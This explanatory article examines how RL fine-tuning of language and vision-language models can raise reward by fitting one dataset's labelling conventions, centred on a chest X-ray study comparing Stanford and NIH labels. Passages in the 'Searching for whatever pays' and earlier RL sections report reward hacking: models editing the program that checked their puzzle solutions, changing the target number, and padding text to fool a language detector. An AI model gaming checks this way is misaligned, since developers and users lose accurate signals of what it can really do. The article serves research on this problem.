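# Reward exploitation of dataset-specific semantics in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language and vision-language models

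## What does it mean for a model to learn a dataset instead of a task?

Reward exploitation of dataset-specific semantics occurs when a model earns more reward by fitting the way a dataset's makers labelled, worded or checked it, without gaining the ability the model's developers wanted to teach. It can happen when developers fine-tune a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower set of problems. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers do this by rewarding answers that agree with a dataset's labels or pass an automatic check. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (Berger, Bergau and colleagues, 2025) used the phrase "dataset-specific semantics" to explain why RL had improved an X-ray model on one hospital's labels and worsened it on another's.

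Two chest X-ray datasets can label the same pale patch in the lung differently. In the Stanford Hospital dataset presented in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar et al., 2019), the label is Lung Opacity, and about half of the training studies carry it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset presented in *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng et al., 2017) has no such label. The nearest is Infiltration, the most common of its eight original disease labels. Radiologists have sometimes used the two terms for the same thing, though *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, 2024) lists "infiltrate" as obsolete. If a developer rewards a model for matching Stanford's label names, the model learns to write "Lung Opacity" and gets no credit for correctly identifying the patch when someone scores it against the NIH labels.

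A table of synonyms would fix that part of the problem. Berger and colleagues in effect used one when they scored their model on NIH images only in nine categories that they could match across the two lists, which left out both Lung Opacity and Infiltration. RL still lowered the model's score on those categories by about a fifth, so vocabulary cannot be the only problem.

### Copying answers and earning rewards

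Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training lowers this loss:

L(θ) = − Σ_j log π_θ(y_j | x, y_<j)

Here x is the prompt (such as an image and a question), y_j is the j-th token of the example answer, y_<j is the tokens before it, and π_θ is the probability assigned by the model with parameters θ. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if the model gave it 0.99. The loss gives the tokens that state a diagnosis the same weight as the tokens that lead up to it. Berger and colleagues took their example answers from Gemini 2.5, a Google model, which was given the correct labels and wrote out reasoning towards them. Their SFT stage therefore also trained the model on the labelling scheme,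 though the scheme was diluted by a lot of radiological prose.

RL fine-tuning supplies no answer to copy. The model samples answers of its own, a program or a second model scores each one, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less so. Then the changed model samples again. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a version of this called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe as a mainstream choice for reasoning models. Older methods trained a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same prompt with one another:

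A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of the i-th answer, A_i is that answer's advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Suppose the model answers one question four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, whether or not the step it belongs to is sound. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

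GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model by clipping the ratio between each token's new and old probability. Most versions then subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, often the model as it was before RL. In early runs, Berger and colleagues saw their model collapse into repetitive output. Clipping and the penalty, together with a correction for stale samples, stopped this.

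The strength of the KL penalty, set by the coefficient β, varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04, and Berger and colleagues set it at 0.15. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) set it at 0.001 and updated the reference model every 400 steps. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps the penalty, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it. These coefficients are only roughly comparable across set-ups, but the performance loss on NIH images occurred under the largest of them. That is consistent with how the penalty works, since it limits how far a model moves from the reference model, regardless of direction.

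### Rewards that a program can check

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows general pretraining into SFT, preference fine-tuning and RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In preference fine-tuning, the score typically comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people like. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic rule, such as checking whether the answer matches a stored one. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether an answer earns the reward.

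*DeepSeek-R1* did most to make such rewards standard. For mathematics, its rule compared the final answer with the stored one, and for programming contests, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A second, equally weighted part of the reward was for using the right format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models on reasoning problems because it had seen models learn to game them in large-scale training, and because retraining reward models takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. With no SFT beforehand, its model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* similarly explains that what people like to read is subjective, whereas a machine can check answers to mathematics and code problems. Research on reasoning in VLMs then moved from SFT towards RL, as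 Yu and colleagues recount, and some groups dropped SFT entirely.

A verifiable reward checks whether an answer matches the stored one, but not whether the stored answer is right or means what a user would take it to mean. *DeepSeekMath* warned early on that RL algorithms rely completely on the reward signal, and gave the example of a mathematics dataset in which about 20% of the annotations were wrong despite careful work by trained annotators. A program can check sets of X-ray labels as easily as it checks sums. Berger and colleagues' simpler reward divides the number of labels shared by the model's answer and the stored answer by the number that appear in either. Those stored labels reflect both the patient's condition and the hospital's way of describing patients.

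### What a label means

A label convention is the set of rules, explicit or not, by which a dataset turns a case into a label, including the categories, the thresholds and the treatment of doubt. Both X-ray collections got their labels from programs that read radiologists' reports, but the programs follow different rules. CheXpert's program reads only the Impression, which summarizes the report, while the NIH program also reads the Findings. When a radiologist writes "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall), CheXpert labels the case "uncertain". The NIH program discards uncertain mentions, so the case looks the same in its data as one without pneumothorax. It also counts any report containing the phrase "normal size" as normal, while CheXpert labels an image No Finding only if its program found no disease, not even a doubtful one.

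Dataset-specific semantics are the meanings that labels and answers have within one dataset because of its conventions and habits of wording, where those meanings differ from the intended task. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. Most work on transfer between hospitals had assumed that p(y|x) stays the same even though the images differ. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argued that p(y|x) changes too. They recommended writing it as p(y|x, c), where c stands for the circumstances of the labelling, and said users should read a model's output as "NIH Pneumonia" rather than pneumonia.

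The plainest evidence from Cohen and colleagues is a comparison of two sets of labels, with no model involved. Other groups had relabelled some of the NIH images by hand, and for pneumonia the new labels agreed with the old ones at an F1 of only 10%. F1 combines precision, the share of positive calls that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found. Part of that gap comes from a labelling convention. The new pneumonia labels came from a Kaggle contest, for which a radiologist had marked each image for lung opacity, and Cohen and colleagues counted every such mark as pneumonia.

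Researchers disagree about how much of this is plain error. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, stress the faults of the labelling programs and show a report reading "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" that one program labelled Pneumonia. Cohen and colleagues doubt that better programs would help much. Two programs run on the same reports from a Boston hospital differed on at most 2.6% of cases for any finding, while three human readers of another set of images failed to agree on airspace opacity 10% of the time. The dispute hardly matters for training, because a model gets the same reward for reproducing an error as for following a labelling convention, provided the error is regular enough to learn.

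### What else a reward can pay for

Besides the intended ability, four things can earn a model its reward, including the label convention and cues in the input. Rafferty and Rajan list breathing tubes and chest drains, which are signs of severe illness, pacemakers, which are associated with chronic heart disease, and text printed on the image. They also trained a classifier that almost always identified which collection an image came from. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) recovered traces of the source from the internal representations of medical VLMs, though it had only folder metadata as a proxy for the hospital. Cues are in the input, while conventions are in the labels. A model that infers heart disease from a pacemaker has not assessed the heart, even by the standards of the hospital that labelled the image. Following that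 hospital's convention does produce answers that are correct by its standards, but they may be wrong by everyone else's.

A model can also earn reward by reproducing memorised answers. Public benchmarks circulate on the web, so their questions and answers may have been in the model's earlier training data, which researchers call contamination. RL then only needs to make the memorised answer more likely. Finally, the verifier may miss errors. It gives full reward to a program that passes every test case but fails on other inputs, and to a correct final number that follows an invalid derivation.

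These four possibilities call for different tests. A held-out test on unseen cases from the same dataset detects a model that has memorised individual training cases, but it shares the convention and most of the cues with the training data. A test with new inputs under the same convention removes the cues specific to one source. Only a test under a different convention can show whether the model depends on one set of labelling rules.

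Berger and colleagues trained on images from the Boston hospital, held some back for validation, and then tested on images from Stanford and the NIH. The Boston and Stanford datasets share a labeling convention. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a check of the Boston labels in which a radiologist sorted 687 reports into CheXpert's 14 categories. Berger and colleagues call the Stanford test in-distribution in one passage and out-of-distribution in another. Both descriptions are fair, because the Stanford images come from a new hospital but are labeled by the same rules.

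A model can score low under a different labelling convention without having lost skill, just as a Stanford radiologist would lose points if marked by NIH rules. Comparing the same model before and after RL is more informative, but a change of hospital usually brings new patients and scanners as well as new rules. Testing on relabelled images, like those Cohen and colleagues examined, better isolates the effect of the convention.

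### Two scores

Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all categories, each counting equally. Suppose a model detects 90 of 100 cases of a common finding, with 10 false alarms, and 1 of 10 cases of a rare finding, with 9 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.9 on the common finding and 0.1 on the rare one, so its macro-F1 is 0.5, whereas pooling all the cases (micro-F1) gives 0.83. A few rare cases can therefore change macro-F1 substantially.

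Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct. If a model answers two questions four times each and gets only one of the eight answers right, its pass@4 is 50% and its average accuracy is 12.5%. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL raised the accuracy of a majority vote among the samples but not pass@K. The paper attributes this to RL making correct answers more frequent without improving the model's fundamental capabilities.

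### Before reinforcement learning

Researchers had found most of these problems years earlier in models trained without rewards. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple classifier could correctly label about 67% of a leading dataset from the second sentence alone, because the crowd workers who wrote those sentences had habits, such as using negative words for contradictions. In visual question answering, Goyal and colleagues reported in 2017 that "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a", so a model could score well on them without the picture. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that pneumonia classifiers often did worse at outside hospitals, and that a network could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly.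 Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others, which made the hospital a useful clue to the label.

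## How can training raise the reward without teaching the intended ability?

A model that always gave the true answer would still lose reward wherever a dataset's label is wrong or follows an unusual rule. Training can recover that reward only by moving the model away from true answers. Both worked examples below are invented, with small numbers that make it easy to see how much reward the model can gain this way and how much worse it then does on other data.

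### Two hospitals, each right 80% of the time

A hypothetical set of X-rays has one yes-or-no label, for pneumonia. The labels are correct for 80% of the images and wrong for the other 20%. The wrong labels follow a rule that a model could learn from the images. For example, the labelling program might mark every patient with a breathing tube as having pneumonia. The reward is 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

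A policy, or a model's way of choosing answers, earns an average reward of 0.80 if it always gives the true diagnosis. If it follows the convention instead, it earns 1.00 but misdiagnoses a fifth of the patients.

If both policies are then tested at a second hospital, whose labels are also right 80% of the time but whose errors are independent of the first hospital's, the truthful policy still scores 0.80. The policy that learned the first hospital's convention scores 0.68. It matches the second hospital's label when both hospitals' labels are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), because two wrong labels must agree when there are only two possible answers. Switching from the truth to the first hospital's convention therefore raises the score by 0.20 at the first hospital and lowers it by 0.12 at the second.

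Assuming that the two conventions err independently gives a score between two extremes. The convention-following policy would score 0.60 at the second hospital if the conventions never mislabelled the same image, and 1.00 if they were identical. It would match the truthful policy's score if half of the errors fell on the same images. Habits that raise a model's score at a new hospital with the old labelling rules can therefore lower it at a hospital with different rules.

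Real models do not start out truthful. Suppose that before training the model is right about 70% of the images, regardless of how either hospital labels them. It scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 at both. If training ends with the model following the first hospital's convention perfectly, its score rises from 0.62 to 1.00 at the first hospital and from 0.62 to 0.68 at the second. A developer would see improvement at both hospitals, although a truthful model would have scored 0.80 at the second. So a model may have fitted the first hospital's convention even if its score on outside data rises.

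This happens only when the errors follow a pattern. If the wrong labels had been random, no policy could reliably score above 0.80, and the truthful policy would be the best. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by training language models on decimal arithmetic with a deliberately faulty verifier. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed final accuracy. When the verifier instead accepted a particular kind of wrong answer, accuracy usually levelled off too low, and in some runs it fell to nearly zero.

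### One step of GRPO

The second invented example follows a single update. The image has two stored labels, Lung Opacity and Support Devices (tubes, wires, pacemakers and the like). The reward is the simpler one from Berger and colleagues, known as the Jaccard score: shared labels divided by all labels named. The model samples four answers:

| Labels in the answer | Shared / all named | Reward | Advantage |
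|---|---|---|---|
| Lung Opacity, Support Devices | 2/2 | 1.00 | +1.50 |
| Support Devices | 1/2 | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| Pneumonia, Support Devices | 1/3 | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| Pneumonia | 0/3 | 0.00 | −1.27 |

The mean reward is 0.458 and the standard deviation is 0.361. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages 0.54, 0.04, −0.13 and −0.46 without changing their signs.

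"Lung opacity" describes a pale patch, and "pneumonia" is one possible cause of it. A radiologist who knew the patient had a fever might well accept "pneumonia" here. The update still makes "pneumonia" less likely, because both answers that contain it have negative advantages.

The two middle answers differ only in that word. The one that omits the patch has a small positive advantage, while the one that offers an explanation for it has a negative advantage. On this image, the reward is therefore higher for missing the finding than for giving it a name that is not on the list. The negative advantage applies to the whole answer, so if the third answer included an accurate description of the patch, training would make that description less likely too.

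If the model had never sampled the first answer, the best of the remaining three would be "Support Devices" alone, and the update would teach the model not to mention the patch. The update could not teach it to write "Lung Opacity", because no answer in the group would contain those words.

### The target creates the incentive

In the two-hospital example, SFT on the same labels has the same optimum as RL. The SFT loss on an image is −log π(label), which reaches zero only when the model gives the stored label a probability of 1. The expected reward under RL is π(label), which is also highest at 1. Following the convention is optimal under both methods, so the incentive to do so comes from the target labels, and changing the algorithm would not remove it.

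SFT and RL have different optima when the labelling convention is inconsistent. If images that look alike get the label Pneumonia 60% of the time, a model minimizes its SFT loss by giving Pneumonia a probability of 60%, but maximizes its RL reward by answering Pneumonia every time. RL can therefore teach the model to always give a label that the labeller only tended to give.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show how close the two methods are by rewriting the SFT gradient, the direction and size of its update, as if it came from RL:

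∇L_SFT = −E_{y∼π} [ (1/π(y|x)) · 1[y = y\*] · ∇log π(y|x) ]

Here E_{y∼π} is an average over answers sampled from the model, y\* is the example answer, and 1[y = y\*] is a reward of 1 for an exact copy and 0 otherwise. The remaining factor, 1/π(y|x), is absent from ordinary RL and gives an answer more weight the less likely the model was to produce it. Conversely, *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) recounts an argument that, under the usual modelling assumptions, GRPO reduces to repeated supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples.

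A reward also doesn't distinguish between good and bad ways of earning it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the expected reward is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, so it stays the same if accepted wrong answers replace correct ones. Their analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, but label conventions can break this assumption. When a yes-or-no label is wrong, it both rewards the wrong answer and withholds the reward from the right one.

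The KL penalty weakens the incentive without changing its direction. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known formula for the best policy under the penalty:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

Here π_ref is the reference model and r is the reward. With β at 0.15, the value Berger and colleagues chose, the optimum raises the probability of an answer with reward 1, relative to one with reward 0, by a factor of about 790. If the reference model gave an answer 1% of the time and no other answer earned any reward, the optimum would give it 89% of the time. A short run on 1,000 images, like theirs, may stop well before that point, but a penalty of this size would still let the model move far enough from the reference model to learn a convention.

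If RL fits conventions more closely than SFT does, the cause must be how each method approaches the optimum, or what else the SFT examples contain.

### RL can only reinforce what the model samples

Because of the extra factor in Wu and colleagues' formula, if the model gives the stored answer a probability of 0.01, the average push towards that answer under plain RL is a hundredth of the push under SFT. A group of four samples would contain the answer only about 4% of the time, compared with 76% at a probability of 0.3. RL should therefore learn a label that the model already produces fairly often faster than one it hardly ever produces.

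In *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often a speech recognition model reproduces errors in its training transcripts. They used recordings of telephone calls to banks, with transcripts written by another model. They trained one version with SFT and another with GRPO, whose reward fell with each word that differed from the transcript. The SFT model reproduced almost all of the wrong words. The GRPO model reproduced 68% of them when the transcript had one error and 27% when it had eleven or more.

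Subtracting the group mean explains much of this. Suppose a transcript has one wrong word out of ten and all four of the model's attempts have the right word there. Each attempt's reward and the group mean both fall by 0.1, so the advantages do not change. The error has an effect only if at least one attempt reproduces it. Kumar and colleagues found the wrong words in only 10% to 30% of the model's attempts before GRPO.

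Running SFT first removed most of this protection. The wrong words then appeared in more than 95% of attempts, and the attempts were so alike that GRPO had little to compare. With the least accurate transcripts, the final word error rate was 14% for GRPO alone, 23% for SFT followed by GRPO, and 32% for SFT alone. With correct transcripts, SFT followed by GRPO did best. Two studies of vision-language models reported broadly similar results. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) trained a model to locate items on a screen from unreliable labels and got better results from RL than from SFT, and *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) found that GRPO tolerates noisy labels moderately well.

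This evidence favours RL, but transcript errors differ from a label convention. A transcriber can write any of thousands of wrong words, so two models seldom make the same mistake, whereas an X-ray model chooses from 14 labels and will often sample the conventional one by chance. Berger and colleagues also ran SFT before RL, the order in which Kumar and colleagues' model lost most of its protection.

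A convention also recurs across cases. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this repetition on a very small model with 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for all 64. Before RL, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. With GRPO, that share fell by 10 percentage points when the wrong answers differed between problems and rose by 66 points when all the problems shared one.

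This happens because all the problems share one set of parameters. When training rewards a wrong answer on one problem, the update makes that answer more likely on the others too, and when training rejects it, the update makes it less likely on all of them. An error that is rewarded on only a few problems is therefore mostly discouraged, while a widespread one is mostly reinforced. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, and the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

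The model had only about 100,000 parameters, the wrong answers came from its earlier supervised training, and in some set-ups the direction of the effect depended on the size of the training steps. But the result fits Kumar and colleagues' finding. RL can filter out scattered labelling errors and strengthen regular ones, and conventions are regular by definition.

Earlier training can also make a model more likely to sample a bad answer. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles and let them edit the program that checked their solutions. Only two of eight models learned to cheat under RL alone. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated and, before RL, trained them on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. After RL, one of these models cheated on 96% of the puzzles, though another, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly cheated at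 all. Measurements for isolated errors, shared errors and cheating thus show that the effect of RL depends on what the model already samples. None of these studies measured this for a medical label convention.

### One number for a whole answer

A reward reduces a long answer to one number, so two ways of reaching the same labels get the same reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training will then favour whichever way is easier. A model that correctly labels an enlarged heart because it detects a pacemaker gets the same reward as one that reaches that label by examining the heart's outline.

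This general claim about RL rests on argument, and it separates RL from SFT less clearly than it seems to. SFT on bare labels leaves the same shortcut open, so the contrast holds only when the SFT examples include written reasoning.

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how RL taught a model to follow a useless cue. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code helps. They attached a tag resembling a web index entry to every factual question. When they put the same tag on school mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40% of them, compared with 1% of untagged problems. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 83% with the tag and 84% without it, so the habit would have had little effect on a reward for correct final answers.

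Attaching tags associated with programming to the mathematics problems did not produce a comparable habit of running code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model improved greatly at factual questions during training but not at mathematics, so it had little success to associate with the programming tags. If they are right, a model may become more prone to shortcuts as it gets better at a task. They did not train a matching model with SFT, so the experiment shows that RL can teach such a cue, but not that RL does so more readily than SFT.

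### Searching for whatever pays

SFT trains on a fixed set of examples, whereas RL generates new answers after every update and so can find behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Egashira and colleagues saw this when they set their verifier to reject every answer in English, even correct ones. Qwen learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing English but added repetitive words that stopped the language detector from classifying it as English. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, two models cheated without any earlier examples of cheating. One of them changed the target number in the puzzle to one that it could reach.

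Repeated training can also widen small differences in probability between equally rewarded answers. Li and colleagues derive that, under simple gradient training, the more likely of two such answers to the same question becomes even more likely relative to the other. If a model starts out reaching the right label by a shortcut 30% of the time and by a proper examination 10% of the time, the gap will tend to grow. The derivation assumes an idealized model in which the two answers share no parameters with each other or with the answers to other questions, and it does not show which route a real X-ray model would use more often.

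These observations show that RL searches, but not whether searching makes it fit labelling rules more closely than SFT does. When the labels are in the training data, SFT can copy a labelling convention directly, without any search. Search matters more when a verifier has a loophole that the example answers never use.

### Written reasoning leaves less room

Suppose an example answer has 200 tokens and the last six give the labels. The labels then account for 3% of the terms in the SFT loss, although they may contribute more to it if they are harder to predict than the prose. SFT also trains the model to reproduce the answer's statements about the heart, the lungs and the outline of the chest, some of which should hold at any hospital. In RL with a Jaccard reward, the six label tokens determine the whole score once the format is right.

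Berger and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They suggest that the model learned diagnostic principles from Gemini's written reasoning that do not depend on one hospital's labels, but this remains a hypothesis. On held-out images from the Boston hospital, a version trained on labels alone had a higher pooled F1 than the version trained with reasoning (0.461 against 0.415). They reported NIH results only for the version with reasoning. A labels-only result on the NIH images would have helped to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of SFT.

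The written reasoning may also be unreliable, because Gemini saw the stored labels before writing it and could have justified the convention instead of describing the image. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that this extra constraint did harm when the reasoning was faulty. Accuracy fell as the share of corrupted examples in the SFT data rose. GRPO afterwards brought accuracy back almost to the level of models trained on clean examples, even when every SFT example had been corrupted.

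### Staying close to the starting model

RL may also distort a model less than SFT does, because it learns on-policy, from answers the current model produces, and so tends to find solutions near where it started. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on language and robot tasks and found that RL, even without a KL penalty, caused models to lose much less of their earlier abilities at similar performance on the new task.

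A small experiment with handwritten digits shows why. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so the model could earn the reward for an image of a 4 by answering 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. RL could keep whichever of these answers the model already tended to give, while SFT had to copy the ones in its examples. When Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the set of correct labels closest to the starting model and used those for SFT, it caused even less forgetting than RL, so the choice of labels again mattered more than the algorithm.

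*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise traces the advantage to on-policy data. It found that SFT could also cause much less forgetting when the current model generated new examples for each epoch (one pass through the data). How far a model drifts from its starting point probably doesn't fully explain how much it forgets. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models that had drifted almost equally far kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.

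These experiments measured forgetting, which differs from fitting a convention. The even-number task left RL free to choose among several correct answers, whereas a chest X-ray has one stored list of labels, and only that exact list earns full reward. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a related theoretical result, that RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training task, while SFT strengthens only those in its examples. If following the convention works on the training task, RL will strengthen that too.

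Training that keeps a model close to its original behaviour may even favour learning the dataset's wording over the intended ability. Changing "pneumonia" to "lung opacity" at the end of an answer is a small change for a model that already uses both terms, while learning to recognise something new in the image is probably a much larger one. If both earn the same reward, a method biased toward small changes should change the wording first. This is an inference from Shenfeld and colleagues' results, and testing it would require a dataset in which the two changes can be distinguished.

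## What did the chest X-ray experiment find?

Berger and colleagues tested whether the training recipe behind DeepSeek-R1 would help a small model read X-rays when its developer has little data and a single graphics processor. They started from MedGemma-4B, a Google VLM with about four billion parameters and extensive medical pretraining, and named the trained model ChexReason. RL raised its score on Stanford X-rays by 23% and lowered its score on NIH X-rays by 19%, and they concluded that the reward had fitted the model to one way of labelling. They posted the paper on 28 December 2025 and revised it five days later. There seems to be no replication or published reply, so the best check on their conclusion is the per-label scores they published with it.

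### Training ChexReason

The training images came from *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, a collection of 377,110 X-rays from Boston. Berger and colleagues picked 2,000 images for SFT and another 1,000 for RL, favouring images with rare labels until each label appeared in at least 5% of the sample. They used only positive labels, so findings that radiologists had called possible presumably counted as absent.

Gemini was given the correct labels when it wrote the SFT examples, but was instructed to write as if it were reasoning without them. Radiologists in Bonn reviewed the output for 100 images while the team refined those instructions. SFT changed only the language part of the model, so it could change which words the model attached to a visual feature but not which features the image encoder extracted.

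In the RL stage, the model wrote four answers per image. Berger and colleagues tried two rewards in separate runs. The "hard" reward was zero unless the answer had one block of reasoning followed by one block of labels. Answers in that format received their Jaccard score, minus a penalty if they were very short.

The "nuanced" reward gave 100 points for an exact match. Otherwise it gave up to 30 points for the share of stored labels that the model found and up to 20 for the share of the model's labels that were correct. It subtracted points for false alarms, especially for common labels, and for relying on one label in more than 70% of recent predictions. It subtracted 100 points for any label outside CheXpert's list. If the stored labels were Lung Opacity and Support Devices, an answer of "Support Devices" would score 35 points, and adding the NIH term "Infiltration" would bring the total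 well below zero.

The nuanced reward performed almost the same as the hard reward on held-out Boston images, with a macro-F1 of 0.257 compared with 0.258.

### Two lists of fourteen labels

Berger and colleagues tested the model on 518 Stanford images and 488 NIH images. CheXpert and the NIH collection use different labels and different rules for extracting them from reports. CheXpert's 14 labels are 12 kinds of abnormality, Support Devices and No Finding. The NIH list has 14 diseases, including Infiltration, Emphysema, Fibrosis and Hernia, which have no CheXpert counterpart. It splits CheXpert's Lung Lesion into Mass and Nodule, and its closest match for Pleural Other is Pleural Thickening.

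Nine categories remained after the matching: Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Edema (fluid in the lungs), Lung Lesion, No Finding, Pleural Other, Pneumonia and Pneumothorax. Berger and colleagues left out pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, although both collections have a label for it. They gave no reason, but the NIH label is broader because Wang and colleagues also count fluid around the heart towards it.

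Labels with the same name also have very different frequencies in the two datasets. Irvin and colleagues report that edema is positive in 26% of CheXpert's training studies. It is positive in 2% of NIH images. The No Finding label applies to 9% of the CheXpert studies and 54% of the NIH images. These differences are partly due to the patients and partly due to which diseases each dataset lists. When the NIH team extended its list from eight diseases to fourteen, the number of images without a finding fell from 84,312 to 60,412, even though the collection had grown slightly.

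In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked how well the NIH labels describe the images by reviewing 50 images for each label. Of the images labelled Edema, 76% passed a lenient standard, which accepted any image that could plausibly show the finding, and 40% passed a standard closer to clinical practice. Most of the images labelled Emphysema showed air under the skin, which is a different condition from the lung disease emphysema.

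A model that agreed with Oakden-Rayner's clinical standard on every image would find edema in only 40% of the images with the NIH edema label, so its F1 could not exceed 0.57 even with no false alarms. The SFT version of MedGemma scored 0.53. The limit is approximate because it is based on one reader's review of 50 images per label.

### The published result

Before fine-tuning, MedGemma-4B had a macro-F1 of 0.362 on the Stanford images. SFT lowered it to 0.282, and GRPO then raised it to 0.346. On the NIH images, SFT raised macro-F1 from 0.243 to 0.299, and GRPO lowered it back to 0.243.

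Berger and colleagues took this as evidence that GRPO had aligned the model with CheXpert's labelling convention instead of with features of disease that look the same everywhere. On this reading, patterns learned from the Boston labels also helped the model at Stanford, which shares the convention, but not at the NIH. They credited the SFT model's better NIH score to Gemini's written reasoning, and they thought RL had then weakened what the model learned from it.

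They also argued that RL fine-tuning itself causes the problem, at least for small models trained on standard benchmarks, and not their shortage of data. Their evidence was a second model, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, which scored 0.755 on the Stanford images and 0.297 on the NIH images.

### The larger model

*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained NV-Reason. Radiologists talked through 100 X-rays. A language model then rewrote about 100,000 Boston reports in the same style and produced some 500,000 follow-up questions and answers. Nvidia trained NV-Reason on this text with SFT, then on 227,000 Boston cases with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per image. The reward was again a Jaccard score over CheXpert's labels, multiplied by a check on the format, with a penalty for short answers. The team left out the KL penalty to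 avoid tying the model to noisy synthetic text.

NV-Reason scored 61% lower on the NIH images than on the Stanford images. That gap is between two datasets, whereas ChexReason's 19% fall compares scores on the same images at two stages of training. Berger and colleagues had no NIH score for NV-Reason before RL, so they cannot tell whether RL lowered it. NV-Reason scored 0.297 on the NIH images, practically equal to the 0.299 of their SFT model, which was the best result in their comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the general-purpose model Nvidia started from, scored 0.062.

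F1 also depends on how common a finding is. A model that detects 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients has an F1 of 0.82 if 40% of patients have the finding, but 0.43 if 5% do. Berger and colleagues did not publish the number of positive cases in either test, so readers cannot tell how much of NV-Reason's fall comes from this.

The Stanford score is uncertain too. Myronenko and colleagues reported 0.600 for their model on 518 Stanford images, but Berger and colleagues measured 0.755 for it on what appears to be the same test. Nearly two-thirds of the gap comes from Fracture, Lung Lesion and Pleural Other. MedGemma's average over five major findings also differs, at 0.34 in one paper and 0.49 in the other. The wording of the prompt may explain that difference, since Myronenko and colleagues note that another medical model scored better when asked about each label separately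 than when asked about all of them at once. Whatever the cause, the two papers' scores for the same model differ by more than twice the 0.064 that GRPO added on the Stanford images.

### Averaging over the same labels

The Stanford scores are averages over 14 labels and the NIH scores are averages over nine, so the 23% gain and the 19% loss concern different sets of findings. Berger and colleagues did not compare the two on the same labels, so the middle column below gives a Stanford average recalculated from their per-label scores for only the nine labels in the NIH test.

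| Model | CheXpert, 14 labels | CheXpert, 9 shared labels (recalculated) | NIH, 9 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
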